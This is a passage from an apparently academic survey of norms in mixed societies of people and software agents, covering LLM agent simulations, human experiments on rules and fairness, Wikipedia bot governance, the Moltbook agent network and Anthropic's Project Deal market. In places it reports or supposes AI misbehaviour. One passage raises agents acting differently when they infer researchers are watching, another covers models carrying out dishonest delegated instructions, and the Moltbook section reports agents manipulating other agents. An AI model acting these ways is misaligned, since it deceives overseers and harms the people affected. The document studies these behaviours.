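None of these agents acts for a particular person, so a bad outcome affects nobody outside the simulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source market simulation, comes closer to the sociotechnical systems of Chopra and Singh because some of its agents represent customers and others represent businesses. The agents search for one another, ask questions, sometimes negotiate and then complete a sale. The study uses invented customers and businesses to measure gains in economic welfare and to examine how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias.

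Suppose two customers want the same repair, and one customer's agent negotiates a price of 65 while the other's accepts 95. As with the shared battery, this gap would not show up in total welfare, because whatever a customer overpays goes to the business.

Researchers can use the simulation to find out why one customer gets a better price than another. If they swap the two customers' models and the better price moves with the model, the cause is unequal agents. If the same customer still gets the worse price, the cause is more likely to be the market's rules or how businesses treat that customer. The first problem might call for a minimum standard for agents, and the second for a norm against discrimination.

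### How a group acquires a bias

A society can also become biased even when no individual agent is. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game, in which agents try to pick the same letter. In each game, two of the 24 agents, chosen at random, each pick a letter from a list of ten. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games. The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a wider group.

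Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. The result is only a descriptive norm, like the habits in the berry worlds.

Some letters won much more often than others, although interchangeable letters should win equally often. To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Llama-3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and 56.3% of the time by their third.

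The bias came from how agents interpreted their history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulate, because an agent that meets more M players succeeds more often with M.

This is some of the best experimental support for judging a society as well as its members. An auditor who tested each agent before its first game would find no preference and miss the bias that appears when the agents interact. The letters are harmless, and Flint Ashery and colleagues leave tests of norms about gender or race to later work.

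They also measured what share of agents must always play the other letter to overturn an established one. The share ranged from 2% with Llama-3 to 67% with Llama-2, while an earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. The 2% was one agent in a population of 48. That population was twice as large as the others and its agents remembered only three games, so the range reflects more than the choice of model. Even so, thresholds varied between the other models and between the two letters. The rules of the game encourage a convention, but the model largely determines which one wins and how easily a minority can replace it.

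### Whether the agents already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, suggest that the models may produce these conventions by reproducing a known result from descriptions of such games in their training data. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup was familiar. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that the game would converge.

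In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models how many players were involved, and every response was two. They argue that advice suited to two players does not produce agreement in a population, because different pairs would stick with different letters.

Suppose each agent repeats its letter after a match and adopts its partner's letter after a mismatch. When an agent using Q meets one using M, they swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter never changes and the population never converges. Real populations did converge, so their agents must have used more of their history than this textbook rule does.

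Memorisation explains the collective bias and the stubborn minorities even less well. No textbook recommends M over Q, and an agent merely reciting the expected ending would not abandon an established letter. But Barrie and Törnberg's warning applies more strongly to games with famous results. Flint Ashery and colleagues report that in their informal tests, most models' answers about the ultimatum game gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The shared fishery and the public goods game are also standard in economics courses.

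An agent that recognises a game may also infer that researchers are watching. It may then behave in ways it expects them to approve of, but overfish or collude when it works for a company. Piatti and colleagues worded their instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation, but a scenario in which five fishermen share a lake still sounds like an exercise. Researchers could check for this effect by hiding the same incentives in an ordinary task, such as several agents scheduling jobs on a shared computer, and comparing the results.

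### Prompts, copies and people

Small changes in a prompt can reverse a result. Curvo and colleagues replaced the fishery with a house where rubbish piles up and the housemates have to remove it, a version they describe as mathematically equivalent. Eight models that had failed in the fishery also played this version, and five of them survived every run. Agents in the house discussed taking turns, which agents in the fishery had not done. The researchers suggest that the models learned the custom of sharing chores in training.

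Anyone who claims that a model "cooperates" therefore needs to specify the story as well as the incentives. Some findings are more robust. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the settings of their game and retold it as a narrative for one cooperative and one uncooperative model, the difference between the two models largely remained.

Another difficulty is that most of these societies consist of copies of one model. GovSim's standard runs use five instances of the same model and always take its most probable next word, so the agents differ mainly in what has happened to them. Such agents agree easily, which makes them a poor test of whether a norm can reconcile people with different values. A hundred runs of one model also give little information about other models, even though they describe that one precisely.

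Some researchers hope that language models could eventually replace people in experiments. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* describes this hope but accepts that the behavioural sciences will still need human participants. As its title states, a static network cannot stabilize cooperation among the models, which is one reason for caution about simulated societies. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* gives another reason, that biases in the models may distort simulated debates. For example, agents tend to reject false claims, often because of safety filters, whereas some people in a human debate would believe them.

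The results above contain similar mismatches. Llama agents matched people's contributions but used the opposite kind of sanction, so a researcher who compared only the contributions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how people sustain them. Designers of institutions want to predict how people will respond when the rules change, and a model that reproduces people's average behavior may still respond differently.

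These objections matter less when the question is about software agents themselves. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they do not use models as substitutes for people. If companies deploy such agents to trade or negotiate, the agents' tendency to collude matters even if no human trader shares it. Researchers then have to show that the tested agents resemble the deployed ones in model, prompt and incentives, and to repeat the tests when a company changes any of these.

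## Experiments with people

Language-model agents may not behave as people do, so designers still have to test their rules on people. Researchers have used experiments to study what people value, which rules they accept, and how their behavior changes when a machine takes over part of a task. Most of these experiments are short, and participants are usually strangers playing for small sums.

### Imagined and real dilemmas

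Elessar's simulated users got their preferences from students' answers about imagined situations. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested how well such answers match what people actually do. They led 192 students, one at a time, into a room with two cages, one holding a single mouse and the other five. An experimenter explained that a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the scene and said what they would do.

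In the room, 84% of the students pressed the button. Among those who imagined the scene, only 66% said they would.

All the students had also rated how acceptable it is to sacrifice one person to save several in ten imaginary dilemmas. The ratings predicted the imagined choice about the mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no relation. For the real choice the ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. The ratings did predict how much the students who made the real choice doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt about it.

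The study does not show that moral opinions guide imagined choices but not real ones, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant result in another do not show that the groups differ. Two commentators, Evans and Brandt, tested the difference directly and found that it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small for this test, with less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The students also suspected that no shock would follow. On average they put the chance of this at 55%, though only 12 were certain. Leaving out those 12 did not change the results.

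*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a follow-up by Bostyn, Roets and a larger team, used people instead of mice and gave them real shocks. Each of 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or to redirect it to a third. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted real choices "moderately", according to the preprint. In the essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

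Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, also found a connection, over a much longer period. He recruited 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley questions four to five years earlier. In the new version, the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and some decisions had real consequences. People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier study were more likely to always minimise lost bonuses. But more than four in five participants minimised lost bonuses whenever there were bonuses on both tracks, so there was little variation between people to predict.

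Murukannaiah and colleagues relied on the mouse experiment when they wrote that asking people which values they prefer is "likely to be futile". The later studies suggest this is too strong. Answers to hypothetical questions contain some information about what people will do, though too little to configure an agent for one person. Average answers can mislead too, since students who imagined the mice were twice as likely to do nothing to spare the five as students who faced real mice.

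### Learning values from conduct

Murukannaiah and colleagues propose that an agent learn its user's value preferences by observation instead of asking. It would use what the user does, whether the user approves of the agent's actions, and whether other people sanction those actions. It would also have to reason about why the user acted. If Frank posts publicly from the Olympiad, deletes a post that Gimli made from home, and gets a complaint from Harold after Times Square, Gimli has evidence of all three kinds.

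Conduct has an advantage over surveys because it comes from real situations, with their context and consequences. But the same action can reflect different values. In the shock experiment, some people who spared the single volunteer refused on principle to harm anyone, some thought that two people in pain at least had each other, and some wanted to leave the outcome to fate so that they would not be responsible. An agent that recorded only the choice would treat them all alike, and would then be wrong about many of them in the next situation.

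In the second round of that experiment, the participants faced the same choice again after watching the volunteers receive the shocks. About a third of them switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Their values had not necessarily changed, because a person who cares about fairness over time will choose differently once somebody has already suffered. Elessar defines a context by place, company and activity, so an agent using this definition would treat the two situations as identical and infer that the user was inconsistent. The definition would also need to include what each person has already suffered.

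Another difficulty is that people may act out of habit and simply accept a default. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) gave people a default amount to extract from a shared resource. Compared with a control group that had no default, a high default increased extraction and a low one reduced it. Both effects faded, but the low default's effect faded sooner. An agent that watched only the early rounds would have learned mostly about the effect of the default and mistaken it for people's greed or restraint. This problem is likely to be common, since most apps have defaults.

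People also act under constraint and by mistake. Grace might let an insurer track her car because she can't afford the premium without tracking, and an agent could wrongly infer that she cares little about privacy. If it then shared her location more freely, she would lose even more privacy because she lacked money. Learning from sanctions has a similar bias, because it depends on people being able to object. Harold can complain to his nephew, but a hospital patient who never finds out about a disclosure can't, so the agent would receive no signal that anything was wrong.

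These objections are reasons not to rely on conduct alone. An agent could guess from conduct and then ask about the particular case, for example whether Frank wants to keep sharing publicly while he is with Harold. A question about something Frank did last week is closer to real life than a trolley problem. His correction would also help distinguish a value from a habit, provided the agent doesn't present its guess as another default.

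### Choosing a rule behind a veil

Knowing what each person values does not determine which rule a group should adopt. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned Rawls's thought experiment into a game in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*. Participants harvested trees in groups where some players had much richer plots than others. An AI assistant could follow the principle of raising the group's total harvest, which meant mostly helping players who were already well placed, or the principle of giving priority to the worst-off.

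Participants who chose without knowing their own position favoured the worst-off more often than those who knew it. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when switching would have benefited them, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their decisions. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, which matters because Harsanyi had suspected that maximin merely expressed extreme caution.

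This is useful evidence about how to consult people. A designer could ask stakeholders to choose a rule before they know their role in the system, and could expect them to be somewhat more impartial and less likely to regret the result. But the experiment offers weaker support for Rawls's principle. Participants chose between two options, so they could not vote for a high total with a guaranteed minimum, which many people might have preferred to both. The veil also hid only their position in a game. They still knew their income, talents and politics, which Rawls's veil would have hidden.

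### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let participants compare rules by playing a game under them. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution rule determined what each player got back. One player, the "head", received 10 coins a round. The three "tail" players each received the same amount: 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, depending on the group.

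Three of the rules represent familiar political positions. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins each player contributed, so a poor player who gives everything gets more than a rich player who gives half.

Suppose the tail players have 2 coins each and contribute both, while the head contributes 5 out of 10. The fund is then 1.6 × 11 = 17.6 coins.

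| Rule | Head gets back | Head ends the round with | Each tail player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, which looks best for the tail players, the head would have more by contributing nothing and keeping all 10 coins. The fund would then shrink to 9.6 coins and each tail player would get 3.2, the same as under the libertarian rule. A redistribution rule therefore has to keep the richest player contributing. In the experiment, heads under the liberal egalitarian rule contributed less when the other players were poorer.

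Koster and colleagues used machine learning to look for a more popular rule. They first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played the game. These simulated players voted for whichever rule gave them more relative to their endowment, because this had best predicted real votes in pilot studies. A learning system then adjusted a redistribution rule to win as many of these votes as possible. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

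| Rival rule | Votes for the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested players | 57.2% |
| People acting as referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They rewarded poor players too little for giving a large share of what they had.

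Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the trained rule pays players according to the share of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The rule trained on self-interested players gave most of the fund to the three tail players, who had three of the four votes. The heads then stopped contributing, and everyone did worse, including the majority that the rule was meant to please. Simulating players as rational calculators gave the designers a poor prediction of what people would accept, except where all players started with equal amounts.

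### Whether winning the vote makes a rule just

The most unequal groups, where the distribution of resources was most contentious, were an exception to the overall vote shares. In these groups, the trained rule got only 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, so there was no reliable preference for either.

A larger problem is that every vote counts equally, however much the voter stands to lose. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less acute here because the disadvantaged outnumbered the advantaged, as they do in most real economies. If the numbers were reversed, with three players on 10 coins and one on 2, a rule that gave the whole fund to the three rich players might win three votes out of four. Training a system to win votes would then favour that rule. The experiment did not include such a group. The researchers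 suggest changing the training objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. Somebody would then have to choose the protections on grounds other than the vote.

The votes are also limited as evidence of what players thought was just, because players knew their position and had just seen their earnings. In the pilot studies, the best predictor of their votes was what they had received. People behind a veil of ignorance might well have voted differently. Players also could only choose between two rules that the researchers had prepared, whereas Ostrom's third principle gives the people affected a say in changing the rules.

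Still, a rule that most participants have tried and chosen has at least some claim to their compliance, whereas a designer who imposes maximin has to defend it to people who reject it. The voting procedure in this experiment also gave minorities more influence than ordinary majority rule does. The chance of replaying under a rule equalled its share of the four votes, so a lone dissenter had a one-in-four chance of getting their way, and nobody could gain by voting insincerely. A vote is therefore one good reason to accept a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule treats the outvoted fairly.

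### A planner that pursues total welfare

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later dropped the votes and trained a planner to maximise the total number of units the players kept (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). Four players share a pool of at most 200 units. In each round, the planner allocates units to the players, who return as many as they like and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40%. If the planner hands out the whole pool, the players must return at least 200/1.4 ≈ 143 units, or about 71%, to refill it.

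Two simple allocation rules failed in opposite ways. When the planner gave everyone an equal share of the pool, players could keep their units and rely on others to refill it, and only 5% of the games lasted all 40 rounds. When it gave players units in proportion to what they had last returned, 60% of games lasted that long, but never with all four players still active. Players who returned nothing received nothing, so they had nothing to return in the next round. This poverty trap often left one person with the whole pool.

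The trained planner kept 65% of the games going to the end, and all four players were still active in 55% of those. Players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The planner was more generous when the pool was full. It excluded players who returned too little, but usually for only a few rounds. This fits the simulations of Ostrom's principles, where graduated sanctions helped.

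The planner reduced inequality without being instructed to. Excluded players can't help refill the pool, so keeping them in raised the total. A designer can't count on this where some people need more than they can ever return. The total would then be higher without them, and a planner with the same objective could learn to exclude them permanently.

Koster and colleagues then studied the planner's decisions and wrote a simpler rule that imitated them. The rule worked as well as the planner and was more popular with players. This is encouraging for accountability, because an excluded player is entitled to ask for a reason, and people can give one if they can explain the rule.

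### When a machine takes over part of the task

Agents such as Gimli act alongside people, rather than above them as a planner does, and may change how people treat one another. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied this in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. Pairs of participants remotely drove small robotic vehicles towards each other on a road where someone had to give way. Without assistance, drivers could develop a habit of taking turns.

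Automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering, which swerved to avoid a crash, stopped reciprocity from developing, and the effect persisted after the researchers switched the steering off. Letting drivers message each other did not help, because those with automatic steering rarely did so. A likely explanation is that braking leaves drivers to work out who goes first, while steering resolves the encounter for them, so they have no favour to return and no reason to talk.

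An engineer who tested the steering system only for crashes would miss this effect. The effect supports Chopra and Singh's case for evaluating the system as a whole, because the device harmed a norm that existed only between the drivers. It may also matter for Gimli. If the app silently protected Harold's privacy every time, Frank might never learn to ask his uncle before posting, and Harold would be unprotected when Frank used another phone.

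Delegation can also weaken the norms people apply to themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report die rolls that determined their pay. Most were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Some participants instead delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, choosing training data, or setting a goal between accuracy and profit. Cheating was most common among those who set a goal, which let them profit from false reports without telling the machine to lie.

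Language models did little to restrain dishonest participants, and carried out plainly dishonest instructions given in words more often than human agents did. Explicit prohibitions for the specific task reduced the models' compliance more than general appeals to ethics did.

Under Chopra and Singh's account, a principal who picks "maximise profit" remains accountable for the false reports that follow. The experiment suggests that designers need to make this explicit, because people seem to feel less responsible when they can keep their instructions vague. Requiring users to state a rule would remove some of the vagueness and leave a record for auditors. But a determined cheat could still write a dishonest rule, and the requirement would inconvenience honest users who find goals easier to express.

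### Writing a common position with a machine's help

In all these experiments, researchers wrote the rules or the options. By contrast, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied groups that had to produce their own text. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote down their opinion on a contested public question. A language-model system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected one by combining the predicted rankings. Members then criticised the statement and the system revised it.

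Participants generally preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their opinions moved closer together during the process. The statements also gave some weight to dissenting opinions. In this respect the procedure improves on a vote between two fixed options, because a minority can influence the text.

The participants did not talk to one another, however. They sent opinions to a machine and judged what it returned, so they had little chance to question each other's reasons or to learn whom a policy would hurt. If deliberation is valuable partly because it makes people accountable to each other, the procedure leaves out much of that value. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on a false claim.

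Selecting statements by predicted approval also risks favoring vague ones, because they are easy to approve. Frank and Harold might both endorse "people should respect each other's privacy online" and still disagree about Times Square. A norm in Singh's notation would need to specify who owes what to whom and under which condition, and disagreement tends to reappear over those details. Researchers could test this by asking groups to draft a rule, showing members cases that fall under it, and counting how often they agree on the verdict.

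### Half an hour and a few pounds

The voting game paid at most £8 and took 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for players to learn how a rule works and to resent a free rider. But the game is much too short to test what Rawls called the strains of commitment, because a head player who disliked the winning rule had to put up with it for only four more rounds.

The players could not switch groups, recruit allies or amend the rule, and their endowments came from a random draw. Outside the laboratory, rich people often believe they have earned their wealth, and they may resist redistribution more than a head player who knows that the computer picked them. Players learned the rules only by playing, and did not know whether a person or a machine had designed them. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would trust a rule they knew an AI system had designed.

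Early behaviour may also fail to predict later behaviour, as happened when the effect of defaults faded. A norm that holds for ten rounds may weaken once its novelty wears off or somebody finds a loophole. Another may fail at first but succeed after people have learned to enforce it.

Simulation can't easily fill the gap. When Koster and colleagues ran their planner with simulated players, games lasted an average of 271 rounds, compared with 32 under equal allocation. No person in the first experiment had played more than 40 rounds. The simulated players matched people closely within that range, but beyond it their behaviour was extrapolated from short games, and they could not tire of the planner or organise against it. A better test would bring the same groups back every week for several months, let members leave or propose amendments, and record whether the people who do worst under the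 rule still follow it.

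## Observations of mixed societies in use

Volunteers have edited Wikipedia alongside software agents, which they call bots, since 2002, a much longer record than any half-hour experiment provides. The volunteers can leave, object to a bot or propose new rules, and the site keeps a public log of edits. Researchers can use running systems like this to study how people and agents behave when the people care about the work. These systems rarely have a comparison group, though, so the causes of that behaviour are harder to establish than in a laboratory.

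### How Wikipedia approves and stops bots

Wikipedia's bots do repetitive work such as repairing links, removing deleted images and undoing vandalism. The English edition's bot policy requires anyone who wants to run a bot to apply separately for each task, describe exactly what the bot will do and show that other editors want it done. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, usually allows a short trial first, during which the operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes. Other editors can comment before the group decides.

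An approval resembles an authorisation in Singh's notation and covers only the task described. An operator whose bot removes deleted categories from articles must apply again before the bot may remove deleted files. The policy also rules out most unsupervised changes that depend on context, including spelling corrections. A bot that corrected every misspelling would also alter those in a quoted eighteenth-century letter.

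Each bot has its own account, and the account's page must identify the operator. The operator must repair any damage the bot does and answer questions about it promptly and politely, from an account other than the bot's. An operator therefore can't refer a complaint to the software, just as Finn, the lender in the mortgage case, couldn't refer the regulator to its algorithm.

Editors who notice a fault first contact the operator. If the problem is serious, they can use the stop button that many bots have, or ask an administrator to block the account. Any administrator may block a bot that runs without approval or does something its approval doesn't cover. A block is a form of regimentation because it prevents the bot from editing, but administrators impose it only after the bot has broken a norm. Editors can also ask for a public re-examination of an approval. The Approvals Group may then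 withdraw permission for the task, but it has no authority over the operator's conduct, which other editors handle through ordinary dispute resolution.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, describe how one large job went through this procedure. Wikipedia articles on the same subject in different languages used to be connected by hidden links, which bots kept up to date. Wikidata, a central database, made these links redundant. In February 2013 Adam Shoreland asked permission for his bot, Addbot, to remove them. It was the 32nd task he had proposed for Addbot, and the group approved it within two days. He also got approval from other language communities and set up a page announcing where and when the bot would run. Over 20 days in March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots to the English edition,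 and nobody raised a major objection.

### Whether the bots fight

A researcher with only the edit log could easily mistake the work of Addbot, a Wikipedia bot, for a conflict. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, cancelling another editor's change. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) used reverts to measure disagreement in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people three times. Exchanges between bots were slower than those between people, with about a month between reverts, and some went on for years. A reverted bot was also more likely than a reverted person to revert the other editor in return.

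Tsvetkova and colleagues attributed these exchanges to poor coordination, because volunteers create bots individually and, in their view, had no formal way to coordinate with other owners. They cautioned that the figure of 105 doesn't mean bots are more prone to conflict than people, since bots edit far more and a smaller share of their edits were reverts. Portuguese bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots and German ones 24, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much the bots edited.

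Geiger and Halfaker disputed that most of these reverts were conflicts. They collected the reverts between bots in seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back. Half of the reverts cancelled an edit that was more than 62 days old, a delay that would be unusual in a conflict.

They also traced individual cases through edit histories and discussion pages. In one case, an old title, A, redirected readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States, then at title B. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article from B to C by adding spaces around a dash. Readers who started at A now went to B and then to C, so a bot, Xqbot, changed A to point straight to C. Seven months later another editor moved the article back to B, and a second bot, DarknessBot, pointed A to B again. DarknessBot had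 reverted Xqbot, although both ran identical code for the same task. Any disagreement was between the two editors, over the spacing.

Repairs of this kind and the upkeep of links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts in articles. Geiger and Halfaker sorted the rest by the notes that bots leave with their edits, and concluded that at most 4% were conflicts. A stricter count included only suspicious reverts made less than 180 days after the edit, where the same two bots had clashed more than once on a page. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

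Some of the conflicts were real, and they had different causes. In July 2016 a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug. In another case, Mathbot kept writing links in a long form and FrescoBot kept shortening them from April 2010 to October 2012 before anyone noticed. The developers of these two bots did not disagree, and one changed the code as soon as somebody pointed out the problem.

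People also disagreed about Mathbot. It maintained lists of mathematical topics that linked to pages in ways the site's guidelines discouraged, and other bots kept changing the links to comply. Mathbot's developer thought the lists were useful as they were. After two months and 17,500 words of debate, the editors agreed that the public lists would follow the guidelines and that Mathbot would keep separate lists for the mathematicians' own use. This is adaptation in Chopra and Singh's sense. The stakeholders could see a clash in the log of reverts, but they had to work out which values were involved and revise the arrangement.

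### What the revert count leaves out

Geiger and Halfaker explain better what a revert means, because they examined what the bots were doing. Their percentages are a less direct answer to the earlier study, because they cover the years to 2016, including the peak in 2013, when bots were removing thousands of redundant links. In English articles, bots reverted other bots 13,512 times in 2010 and 99,694 times in 2013. Harmless reverts may therefore make up a larger share of the total for the whole period than for the decade that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. Still, the two studies differ less than their titles suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintain links between languages, and they believed that the move to Wikidata had ended the problem.

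The classification also relies on what operators program their bots to write. CyberBot II described its edits as "rescuing" a source while it was deleting references. To guard against misleading notes, Geiger and Halfaker checked random samples against the actual edits, and they published their data and code. Both have long experience as Wikipedia editors and have worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they can interpret records that would confuse an outsider, but they may also be inclined to judge the community favourably. If an outsider repeated the checks, it would help to settle whether this affected their findings.

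In every real conflict Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem. This is good evidence that the community can correct its bots, though not always quickly, but it doesn't show that the approval procedure prevents conflicts. On the English edition, the median time between a bot's edit and its reversal by another bot rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016. Geiger and Halfaker suggest two explanations, the removal of old links and stronger bot policies, but these changes overlapped in time. Researchers could try to separate their effects by comparing language editions that introduced approval in different years.

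Counting reverts also misses disputes that never reach an article. If the group rejects a bot after a bitter argument, the bot makes no edits, so there are no reverts to count. Geiger and Halfaker found many arguments between people about what bots should do, and left them for later research.

A study of whether benefits and harms are shared fairly would need data on who bears the bots' errors, as well as counts of how often bots revert one another. Anti-vandalism bots sometimes revert newcomers' first contributions, and Geiger and Halfaker mention earlier research on the harm this does. The bot policy lets such bots run unsupervised if the community accepts their rate of false alarms. If a bot reverts 1,000 edits a day and 1% of them are honest, it undoes ten honest edits a day. Established editors set the acceptable rate and benefit from clean articles, while the newcomers most likely to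 suffer from the errors had no part in the decision.

### Norms among the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026. Its agents post and reply to one another in themed communities called submolts. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, software that people use to set up their own agents. Researchers quickly began looking for norms there, and because the posts are public, they could collect tens of thousands.

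*MoltNet* (2026) grouped similar posts from 189 communities into 861 clusters and used a language model to check whether each cluster followed a recognisable convention. The model classified 406 clusters (47%) as following one, and 130 of the communities had at least one such cluster. These conventions are descriptive norms, and the agents might not object if somebody broke them.

*MoltNet* also looked for objections. Agents had begun trading tokens through a protocol called mbc-20, and its machine-readable posts spread into some communities. Agents discussed the protocol in 60 communities that these posts had not reached, and complained about it in 30 of them. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) similarly reports that posts urging other agents to take some action were common, and that potentially dangerous ones were more likely to attract replies that enforced a norm. The paper interprets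 this as early evidence of social regulation without people or central moderators.

A complaint is better evidence of a prescriptive norm than a shared style is, because it expresses an expectation about somebody else's conduct. But developers train many language models to warn people about dangerous instructions, and a model with this training would probably post the same warning outside Moltbook. Researchers could test this by showing the posts to the same models outside the network. If the models objected just as often there, the supposed norm would be a habit from training. If they objected more often after reading other agents' complaints, the case for a social norm would be stronger.

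A rebuke can count as a sanction even when it doesn't change behaviour, but a norm that governs behaviour should have some effect on it. Researchers could also check whether rebuked agents were more likely to stop giving risky advice than similar agents whose posts nobody had criticised.

*Form Without Function* (2026) summarises several accounts of Moltbook, which differ sharply in tone. One study of more than 150,000 agents found that they formed communities around subjects such as philosophy, travel and their own consciousness, and concluded that they did so without human intervention. Another study, of 39,026 posts, found that about 18% contained language urging some action, but that few replies were toxic. Riegler and Gautam studied 19,802 posts and rated the network's risk as "critical" because of widespread hostility to humans, coordinated networks of bots and attempts to manipulate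 other agents.

These findings are partly compatible, since the studies asked different questions about different samples. Agents in one community may warn each other about dangerous code while a coordinated group spreads it in another. An average over all replies would obscure the attacks even if they were serious. The more optimistic conclusion, that the network regulates itself, needs evidence that the warnings reduce harm.

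The claim that agents organise themselves "without human intervention" is also questionable because people set these agents up and can tell them which subjects to discuss or dictate their posts word for word. A public post looks the same whether the agent wrote it unprompted or its owner ordered it. A debate about machine consciousness might reflect what the models learned in training, what the agents read on the site, or what their owners told them to write for fun.

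Researchers can't tell from the posts alone how much people steered the agents. They would need the owners' instructions, the software's record of what started each action, and the agents' other activity. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* recommends that future studies use execution traces and logs of agents' tool use. Owners could volunteer these records, but those running coordinated networks would be least likely to.

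The same gap makes accountability difficult. An editor who objects to a Wikipedia bot can find its operator from the account page and demand an explanation. On Moltbook, many agents can criticize another agent's behavior without anyone learning who, if anyone, ordered it.

### A market where agents traded for employees

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents bought and sold its employees' belongings. *Project Deal* (2026) is the company's own account. Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. A language model interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then listed goods, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without ever checking back with the people they represented. Anthropic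 says no one should deploy agents this way in the real world.

The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everybody's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The employees did not know about this difference, and they learned only at the end in which version they would actually exchange the goods. It was one of the two where everyone had Opus, and the agents in it agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

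| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | No |

The median price was $12, so a gap of $2 or $3 is substantial. In the most striking case, a broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

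This is the strongest causal evidence from any of these cases, because models were assigned at random and the people, their instructions and the goods stayed the same in every version. An unequal result on Moltbook could come from the owners, the models or the communities. The price effects are slightly less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because only completed sales have a price. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its skill at bargaining.

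When a weak agent gets a worse price, money only moves from one side to the other, but when it fails to close a deal that both sides wanted, both lose. An evaluation of a market where agents negotiate therefore needs to cover missed deals as well as prices, and who lost out in each case.

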